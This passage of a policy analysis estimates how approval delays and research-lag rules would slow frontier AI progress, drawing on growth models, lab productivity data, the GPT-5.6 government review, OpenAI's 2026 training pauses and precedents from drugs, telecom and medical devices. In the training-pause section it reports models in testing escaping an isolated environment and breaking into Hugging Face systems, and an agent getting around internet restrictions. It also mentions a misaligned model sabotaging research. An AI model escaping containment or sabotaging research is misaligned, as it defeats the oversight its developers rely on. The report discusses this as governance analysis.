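The factor e^(−λD) is the level of the newest approved model relative to the newest trained one. λ appears on both sides of the equation because slower growth makes a model of age D less outdated, which offsets part of the loss. If growth without a delay is 5x a year, r is ln 5, or 1.61. A three-month review lowers the growth rate to λ = 1.19, or 3.3x a year.

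This equation assumes that research is twice as fast when the model that does it is twice as good, but the link may be weaker. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the median assumption is that doubling AI labour speeds up software progress by only about 23% (a factor of 2^0.3), partly because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way and partly because the compute they need for experiments doesn't double. Growth can still sustain itself with this weaker link if the difficulty of finding improvements rises slowly enough. Using an older model then slows research less, and the equation becomes λ = r × e^(−0.3λD).

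| Review period | Growth per year with the strong link | With the weaker link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5x | 5x |
| 3 months | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| 6 months | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 9 months | 2.3x | 3.4x |

If φ is above 1, growth accelerates. Without a review, the simple model reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 3.1 years if φ = 1.2 and the initial pace is 5x a year. A fixed review prevents this. If the review lasts three months, then during any three months researchers can use only models that existed before that period began, and models of finite capability can produce only finite progress in that time.

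Progress still accelerates in this model. With φ = 1.2, the growth rate itself eventually doubles about every 11 months under a three-month review and about every 23 months under a six-month review. Real progress would slow down earlier as it approached the limits of what software can do. Forethought guesses that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI fully automates AI research.

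### Training time can shrink, but a legal deadline cannot

Training also delays each generation of models, even without a regulator. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examines how much this would slow progress once AI had fully automated AI research. It assumes that developers first improve their software and then train a new model.

Forethought's rough median estimate is that software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. (A software doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips.) Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires training to take half as long. The developer can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and therefore in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about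 20% longer to reach.

In a more extreme scenario where one software doubling doubles the pace of progress, retraining means it takes two. The effect is largest where progress would otherwise accelerate most. In Forethought's main forecast, retraining made almost no difference. The chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without.

Forethought found a much larger effect in a spreadsheet model where training runs still took 100 days when AI took over the research. In the main example, software progress reached infinity in about five months without retraining, about 16 months with retraining, and about ten months with retraining if runs started at 30 days. Across other assumptions, retraining made the process take roughly three times as long with 100-day runs and twice as long with 30-day runs. Some of this slowdown may come from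 splitting the compute, because the version with retraining uses half of it for training and only half for research.

The results differ because research speeds up gradually in the first calculation, which gives developers years to shorten their training runs. In the spreadsheet model, automation arrives suddenly, while developers are still using long runs.

A statutory review is more like the second case, because better software cannot shorten a waiting period set by law. The table shows the effect on a strict chain in which a developer works for 12 months and then waits three months for approval. As AI speeds up the work, the wait takes up a larger share of each cycle.

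| Speed of research | Months of work | Full cycle with review | Speed-up of the full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 12 | 15 months | 1x |
| 2x | 6 | 9 months | 1.7x |
| 4x | 3 | 6 months | 2.5x |
| 12x | 1 | 4 months | 3.8x |

However fast the research became, the full cycle could speed up at most fivefold, from 15 months to the three months of waiting. A law that set only a maximum wait could allow a larger speedup, because officials could use better AI tools to finish their tests early. Developers could also improve an approved model without training a new one, which would avoid the wait unless the rule covered such improvements too. Forethought's examples are better prompts, better tools and methods that let a model run on fewer chips.

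### Doing research with older models

The AI Futures Project has proposed a delay that affects only the research loop. Companies could use a model for AI research only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. They could still sell new models immediately, so the revenue loop would continue. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, which the AI Futures Project thinks would help society respond.

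Since the rule does not hold back the models themselves, the lag in the simple growth model is φD/(1 − φ), without the extra D for a review. A nine-month rule would make new models three months late at φ = 0.25, nine months late at φ = 0.5 and three years late at φ = 0.8.

The rule therefore slows AI most when feedback is strong. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. In the project's modelling, AI progresses faster at low capability levels and more slowly at high ones under this rule than under a requirement to spend most compute on customers and safety research.

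Gan tests such a rule in the model of a single frontier lab described earlier, where an 18-month takeoff leads from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Under the rule, research productivity depends on the AI model from ℓ months earlier, so p(F(t)) becomes p(F(t − ℓ)). Gan finds that the AI model used for research has to be 21 months old to delay the end of the takeoff by 12 months, or 22 months old if the takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed.

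Using an old model slows the lab only a little at first, because capability rises slowly in the early months and the lab's compute keeps doubling every six months. Towards the end, capability rises so fast that even a fairly recent model is much less capable than the newest one. Solving Gan's equation for shorter periods shows how the delay builds up.

| Minimum age of the research model | Delay halfway up the capability scale | Delay at the end |
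|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 9 months | 4.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 21 months | 7.4 months | 12 months |

With the nine-month rule, the lab takes about six months instead of three to get through the upper half of the scale. By contrast, a constant limit on research compute causes most of its delay in the lower half.

The three-month row also shows what a review before internal use might do during a takeoff. If the review also delayed release, the public would get the final model about 6.6 months late, 2.2 times the length of the review. The ratio was similar, at 2.1, for the 60-day wait in Gould and Bostock's simulation.

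Whether this late delay makes AI safer depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. In Gan's main scenario, the 21-month rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.8 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises that probability by 16.8 points, because the lab spends the added months with its most dangerous models.

Enforcement would be harder than for a release gate because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but not if companies could abuse the exemptions.

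### How strong the feedback could become

Forethought has estimated how strong the research loop would be if AI did all AI research. It measured this by the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With compute held constant, progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In Forethought's growth equation, the returns play the role of φ. If only approved models can do the research, and compute keeps growing, the derivation above gives a lag of D/(1 − returns) when the returns are below 1.

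Forethought starts from Epoch AI's finding that the training efficiency of computer vision models doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. It then makes five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
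| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger computers to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Researchers will already have found many of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought's median estimate of the returns is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. Most of the adjustments rest on judgment, and the range includes every case in the growth model. With returns of 0.4, a three-month review would cause a constant lag of five months. With returns of 1, it would lower the growth rate, and at the median, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. The returns would fall as software approached its limits, so φ could start above 1 and later drop below it.

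The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is less sure that full automation would speed up AI at all. It thinks automation might only keep progress on its current trend, because compute could become the bottleneck or each further improvement could take more research effort. Progress could also stay concentrated in areas like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without carrying over to messier tasks. IFP still thinks a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies get closer to full automation.

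### How much AI speeds up research now

Companies have not fully automated AI research, so φ should be lower today than Forethought's estimate for that stage. But AI already does a lot of the work. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since records began in January 2025, although the company's compute had grown a lot too.

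Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks AI cannot do will take up more of researchers' time, and compute may limit progress more.

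Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce to estimate how much AI speeds up research. In the second quarter of 2026, staff added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding. If AI helps only with that half, a standard economic model implies that each researcher gets about 2.8 (√8) times as much done. Kwa lowers this to a central estimate of about 2.5 because AI helps less with the most important code.

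Making researchers more productive speeds up progress by less than their productivity gain, because they still need compute for experiments. Kwa cites a formula in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling research speed would take a 3.5-fold increase in labour.

Kwa also gives reasons why the true effect could be smaller. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and researchers may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, as an uncertain estimate from an earlier METR experiment suggests, each researcher gets only about twice as much done. Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up is not a reliable alternative, because software developers in the same experiment thought AI had made them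 about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

These figures allow a rough estimate of φ. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's conversion, the boost from AI rose from about 1.3x to 1.8x over those six months, or about 1.9x a year. Growth in compute, which is tripling every year, made research about 1.6x as fast each year. Better AI therefore accounted for a little over half of the growth in research speed.

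But larger training runs also improve models directly, without research on better software. If each contributes half of the progress, as Forethought assumes, feedback accounts for about 28% of the frontier's growth. At that share (φ = 0.28), a three-month review before internal use would cause a lag of about 4.2 months.

Anthropic's own figures suggest weaker feedback. In April 2026, the company said that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Staff had reported a fourfold gain, so the required gain would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would much more than double the pace. If Anthropic is right and compute accounts for the rest of research speed,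 φ is only about 0.1, and a three-month review would cause a lag of 3.3 months.

Both calculations attribute the whole increase in code to better models, although staff also learned to use the models better, and both leave out the effect of hiring. They also use data from six months at one company. If AI keeps taking over more of the work, φ will rise. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

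### Whether AI progress has sped up

If feedback were already strong, AI should be improving faster than before, but the evidence is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A steeper trend would not prove that AI caused the speed-up, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research.

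METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines how fast people and AI have been finding more efficient algorithms for seven problems with long public records, including image recognition, text compression, chess and the training of a small language model. None shows a clear acceleration, even though AI contributed to the records for two. The study also found a marked acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Public records might miss the algorithms that matter most here, since companies keep many of their best methods secret.

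Measurements of engineers' work show a clearer change. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers finished more than 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

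Tests of AI models on research tasks are hard to convert into a value of φ. Most of these tests have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for eight or 40 hours, according to METR (2026). A model may also do well on textbook problems without being able to improve a leading company's methods, which its engineers have already refined.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track how their researchers divide their time and how research spending is split between computing and people. It also suggests experiments that compare teams with and without AI. Comparing teams that use the newest model with teams that use one a few months older would come closest to measuring the effect of a review before internal use.

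## What past approval delays did to the pace of innovation

### The government review of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI released the model to the partners on June 26 and to the general public 13 days later, on July 9.

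Quartz reports that about 20 partners had access to the model during that time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after talking with officials, according to Axios. Its engineers therefore used some of the wait to improve the product.

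The review may have delayed the general release by less than 13 days. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing for weaknesses before launch. The review added almost no delay if OpenAI would have finished those tests before a general release anyway, but the full 13 days if it would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26. If compute at the frontier grows 5x a year, a constant 13-day lag would leave it at about 94% of what it would otherwise have been.

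OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3, 56 days after the broad release of GPT-5.6. That is also the average gap between OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to Astra. Astra was late, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson attributed this to a pause in training after a security incident and then extra time spent on safety. Without those delays, Astra would have followed GPT-5.6 unusually quickly, so there is no sign that the government review slowed it down.

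Release dates are a weak test, however. The gaps between OpenAI's releases over that period ranged from 28 to 97 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 25 days. If a review added 13 days to every gap, an observer would need about 30 gaps before the rule and 30 after it to distinguish the change from ordinary variation, or nine years of data at OpenAI's pace. If it added 30 days, about six gaps on each side would be enough. If reviews only pushed the whole series of releases back once, just one gap would get longer, and the average would hardly change.

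There was also little reason to expect a delay to Astra, because the government restricted only the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's researchers could still use it internally. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used other models to help supervise Astra's training. A required review before internal use could have kept a useful tool out of that training run.

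Not all of OpenAI's rivals had to wait. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as the broad release of GPT-5.6. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had already released. By July 9, Fable 5 was available again, but only a few American organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic still released Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, though the dates alone do not show whether the withdrawal delayed them.

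### OpenAI's own training pauses

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training twice in 2026. These pauses resemble an approval delay before training more closely than the GPT-5.6 review does.

The first pause came after OpenAI models in testing escaped from an isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

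The second pause began after an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to stop all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had fixed and tested the system. OpenAI resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

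| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | After two weeks | 14 days |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 | About five weeks, if the hold began when OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | October 1 | 11 days |

The first pause contributed to a delay of several weeks in Astra's release, though OpenAI has not said how much of the delay came from the pause and how much from the extra safety work. The safety work was also OpenAI's own choice. When the company slowed Astra's development in August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

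The second pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on September 22, two days after the incident. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra before its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the flagship's launch to November 17.

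The two Astra models came out 75 days apart, 19 days more than OpenAI's average gap. The 11-day pause could explain part of the difference. So could the longer hold on the largest run, because OpenAI says the runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. But OpenAI had gaps of 77 and 97 days before either pause could have affected them. And 75 days may not be the right figure, because OpenAI released several other models in between. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives an analyst's impression, not a measurement, that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals by September.

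OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. This is better evidence of a research slowdown than the release dates are, although OpenAI did not quantify the effect. Some of the overhead is permanent, including expanded monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored (compute for running models, as opposed to training them). Even if the same overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, it would add a one-time delay of about two months to the lag, as long as compute kept growing 3x a year.

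An ordinary approval delay could do less or more damage than these pauses. OpenAI's engineers had to rebuild the company's research systems while training was stopped, which left them less time to prepare the next run. Engineers waiting for a regulator would be free to prepare it. But OpenAI could decide which work to stop and when to resume it. It moved safety research to the new systems first, continued training at a smaller scale, and shifted many of the idle chips to other models. A regulator might not allow all of this.

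### Later access in Europe

AI companies sometimes release models later in Europe than in the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each EU and UK release date with the US date and gives the most likely reason for any difference, judged from public sources.

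| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of compute or limited language support. Data protection law was the most common regulatory barrier, especially for models that handle images, audio or video. None of these laws set a fixed review period. Companies held models back because they did not know whether the rules allowed the models, or because they had not yet met the requirements.

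Delays became less common over time, and between January and May 2026 no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late. The study suggests that companies got better at complying, had more reason to sell everywhere, and learned how regulators interpreted the law. If so, part of the delay came from learning new rules, which companies have to do only once. A yearly review of each new model would not become rarer in the same way, though companies could get faster at preparing applications.

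Claude 3 Opus shows why late access does not have to slow development. European users of the web app waited 71 days for what was then the highest-ranked model. During that time, Anthropic was selling it in the United States, and European developers could build applications on it through the API. Anthropic could therefore keep earning revenue and learning from users while it worked on later models. If the United States had imposed the same delay, the company would have lost much more revenue and user feedback.

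The 11% and 7% therefore measure regional access, and the frontier could have advanced at the same rate even if every European release had been late. They also combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived, although the two affect customers differently. The study cannot count models that companies never developed because they expected trouble in Europe.

### China's registration system

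Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before offering those services to the public. The rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, so the approval requirement applies only to public release.

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the general public on August 31, soon after the rules took effect. The 168 days in between are a poor measure of how long the review took, because the rules did not exist for most of that time and invited users already had access.

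Registrations then increased quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator, counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of which had registered that year. The system could therefore handle many more applications than in its first months. But the regulator's lists give only approval dates, so they do not show how long companies waited or whether the wait grew. Many of the listed services are also products built on existing models, so the count is weak evidence about frontier models.

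### Products that arrive late and products nobody starts

None of the AI cases shows whether an expected delay discourages companies from starting projects, which could matter more than the delay itself. A company pays for development before it earns revenue, so a longer wait makes that revenue less valuable. If its value no longer covers the cost of development, the company does not start the project.

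Discounting is one reason for the loss. At an interest rate of 10% a year, revenue that arrives a year late is worth about 9% less at the time of the investment. If the product's patent expires on a fixed date, a year's delay also leaves the company one year less to sell without competition.

Delaying products affects the pace of innovation differently from preventing them. Suppose an industry launches ten products a year, and a new rule delays every later product by one year. Companies might start as many projects as before, or they might start 15% fewer. For simplicity, suppose that any drop in projects reduces launches as soon as they resume after the one-year gap.

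| Years since the rule began | Products launched without the rule | With a one-year delay | With the delay and 15% fewer projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 34 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 77 |
| 20 | 200 | 190 | 162 |

A delay alone keeps the industry ten products behind. If companies also start fewer projects, the shortfall grows from 16 products after five years to 38 after twenty. A researcher who compares only the number of launches in the first few years after a rule could easily confuse the two cases.

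### Cancer drugs

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams tested whether companies avoid projects that take a long time to reach the market. They used differences in the length of cancer trials that arise for a medical reason. To show that a drug extends life, researchers usually have to follow patients until enough of them have died. This takes much longer for patients with early-stage cancer, who tend to survive for years, than for patients whose cancer has spread.

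Companies generally patent a drug before its trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing. Longer trials therefore leave less time to sell the drug under patent. If this discourages investment, we would expect companies to run fewer trials for patients who live longer, because those trials take longer.

Budish and colleagues matched several decades of trial records to survival rates for types and stages of cancer. Those with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. They estimated that each additional year before a drug could reach the market reduced research investment by 7% to 23%.

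Cancers with longer survival might attract fewer trials because patients have less need of new drugs, or because these cancers are harder to study. Two comparisons make these explanations less likely. The pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, as expected if companies' concern about profits caused it. It was also much weaker for blood cancers, where regulators often accept earlier signs that a treatment works, so trials can be short even when patients live for years.

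This is good evidence that long delays reduce the number of projects, but these delays come mostly from collecting medical evidence, not from waiting for an official decision. Companies also have to pay to run a trial, whereas waiting for a decision costs much less. The estimated effect of a year of trials may therefore overstate the effect of a year of review. The study also measures investment in research, and the number of successful drugs may not fall by the same percentage, since companies may drop the least promising projects first.

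### Telephone services

A change in American telecommunications rules provides a more direct test of approval requirements. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (James Prieger, 2002) examines new services from the regional Bell companies, the local telephone monopolies created by the break-up of AT&T. The Federal Communications Commission regulated these services strictly for part of the period it covers and more lightly for another part.

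Prieger estimated that the companies introduced at least about 60% more services in the period of lighter rules than they would have if the strict rules had still applied. This effect is on the number of new services, not just their launch dates.

However, the strict rules also required companies to prepare filings and meet conditions on how they offered services, so delay may account for only part of the 60%. While the rules were light, companies may also have rushed out some services that they would otherwise have introduced a few years later, so part of the increase may be a change in timing. A count of services also treats a minor feature and an important new product as equal, while the frontier of AI depends on a few very large projects.

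### Medical devices

Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review than later devices in the same category. These figures imply reviews of about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones.

Stern estimated that a 7.2-month delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a medical device to market. Small companies were less likely than large ones to be first in a new category, which may be because the delay was harder for them to afford. They may also have had other reasons to follow, such as too few staff to run large trials. The comparison of review times does not show how many devices companies decided not to develop.

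The extra review time was mostly unrelated to how technically new a device was. Reviews became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for a device category, which suggests that much of the delay came from deciding what evidence to ask for.

AI regulators could face the same difficulty with the first model that has a dangerous new ability. GPT-5.6 went through its review before the government had published a procedure, and the next company with a similar model could benefit from what officials learned. If followers waited 30 days and the leading model waited 34% longer, the leader would lose about ten days of its lead with each new model. The extra ten days would lower the frontier's growth rate only if later work could not start until regulators made their decision.

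### Whether waiting discourages investment in AI

A year's delay for a drug is comparable to about a month's delay for an AI model, measured by the share of the selling period lost. If a drug would reach the market with 12 years of patent protection left, a one-year delay takes away a twelfth of that time. A one-month delay takes away the same share for a model that would sell well for 12 months before competitors overtook it.

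Many models have less time than that. In Vercel's data on AI traffic, most use goes to models less than two months old. The table shows how a one-month wait affects a company whose competitors do not have to wait. It assumes that revenue comes in evenly and that competitors overtake the model on the same date with or without the review.

| Selling period without a review | Revenue lost to a one-month wait | Expected revenue needed to cover costs |
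|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 1.09 times the cost |
| 6 months | 17% | 1.2 times the cost |
| 2 months | 50% | 2 times the cost |

The last column shows which projects companies would cancel. For a model with a 12-month selling period, these are only the projects whose expected revenue, before the rule, exceeded their cost by less than 9%. A project expected to earn back three times its cost would go ahead in every row of the table. Short product lives therefore make a delay more expensive, but the number of projects companies cancel also depends on how profitable those projects were.

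If all competitors wait equally long, each has as much time to sell its product as before, and most of the loss from the delay disappears. At an interest rate of 10% a year, financing the investment for another month costs only about 0.8% of the amount invested.

Patented drugs are different because their patents expire on dates set by law, so even a delay that applies to every company shortens each one's protected period. The drug estimates therefore probably overstate the effect of a review that applies equally to all AI developers. They are more relevant when only some companies have to wait, as when OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6 while others released new models.

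A review that stretched the whole development cycle could even increase the revenue from each model. If new generations came every 15 months instead of every 12, each model would have three more months before its successor replaced it. Each project would look more attractive to investors, although there would be fewer projects. The extra revenue per model would also help developers pay for a larger next step, which would partly offset the slowdown.

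The effect on scaling also depends on which projects companies would give up. A company might cancel a specialised or medium-sized model because of the cost of a review, but still train its largest model on schedule to protect its market position. The number of AI products would then fall without much change at the frontier. The telephone and cancer studies count projects, so neither can show how much delays would affect the most advanced ones.

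Competition between developers could weaken the effect further. A developer that skips a generation may lose customers to a rival, so it may go ahead with a delayed model that would not be worthwhile without that threat. Smaller developers have less to lose by stopping, so a costly review could drive some of them out before it slowed the leaders.

### Predictable and unpredictable delays

The studies of other industries mostly concern delays whose length companies could not know in advance, while a fixed review period is predictable. Ronald Braeutigam addressed this difference in a theoretical article, *The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation* (1979). Whether uncertainty makes a delay worse depends on what a company can do before the decision, as simple arithmetic shows.

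If the value of launching a model halves with every six months of delay, a company that always waits six months gets 50% of the original value. A company with an equal chance of no wait and a 12-month wait gets either 100% or 25%, for an average of 62.5%. The average wait is six months in both cases, but the company with the unpredictable wait keeps more of the value on average, because the second six months of delay destroy less value than the first.

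The result changes if the company can apply while it still has six months of preparation left. A review that always takes six months then causes no delay, and the company gets the full value. With the unpredictable review, the company launches on time in half of cases and six months late in the other half, so it gets 75% of the full value on average.

| | Always 6 months | Equal chance of 0 or 12 months |
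|---|---|---|
| No preparation during the review | 50% | 62.5% |
| Six months of preparation during the review | 100% | 75% |

Frontier developers are probably closer to the second row, at least for reviews before training, because they have to order chips and build data centres long before a run. A developer could allow for the longest possible wait by applying 12 months ahead, but its plan would then be a year old by the time it was ready to train.

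Relying on these averages also assumes that a company cares only about its average return. A small developer could run out of money during a 12-month wait even if it expected to do well on average. Lenders may charge more for a project with no reliable launch date, and a company may have to start paying for its data centre on a fixed date, even without approval.

How much the risk of refusal matters compared with the risk of delay depends on how quickly a product loses value while it waits for approval. For a project discounted at 10% a year, a 10% chance of refusal reduces expected revenue as much as a delay of nearly 13 months. For the AI model whose value halves every six months, the same chance of refusal is equivalent to a delay of less than one month. A short delay can therefore matter as much to an AI developer as a substantial risk of refusal, while a drug company would usually worry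 much more about refusal.

The GPT-5.6 review was short, but OpenAI could not have planned for its length. On the first day of the limited release, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* promised broader access only "in the coming weeks". Roytburg and Nolan report criticism that the process had no published criteria and no way to appeal. OpenAI accepted the process as a temporary step but did not want it to become the long-term default. A 30-day review with a firm deadline could last more than twice as long and still disrupt OpenAI's plans less, because the company would know the deadline in advance and could use the time to finish its own tests and prepare the launch.
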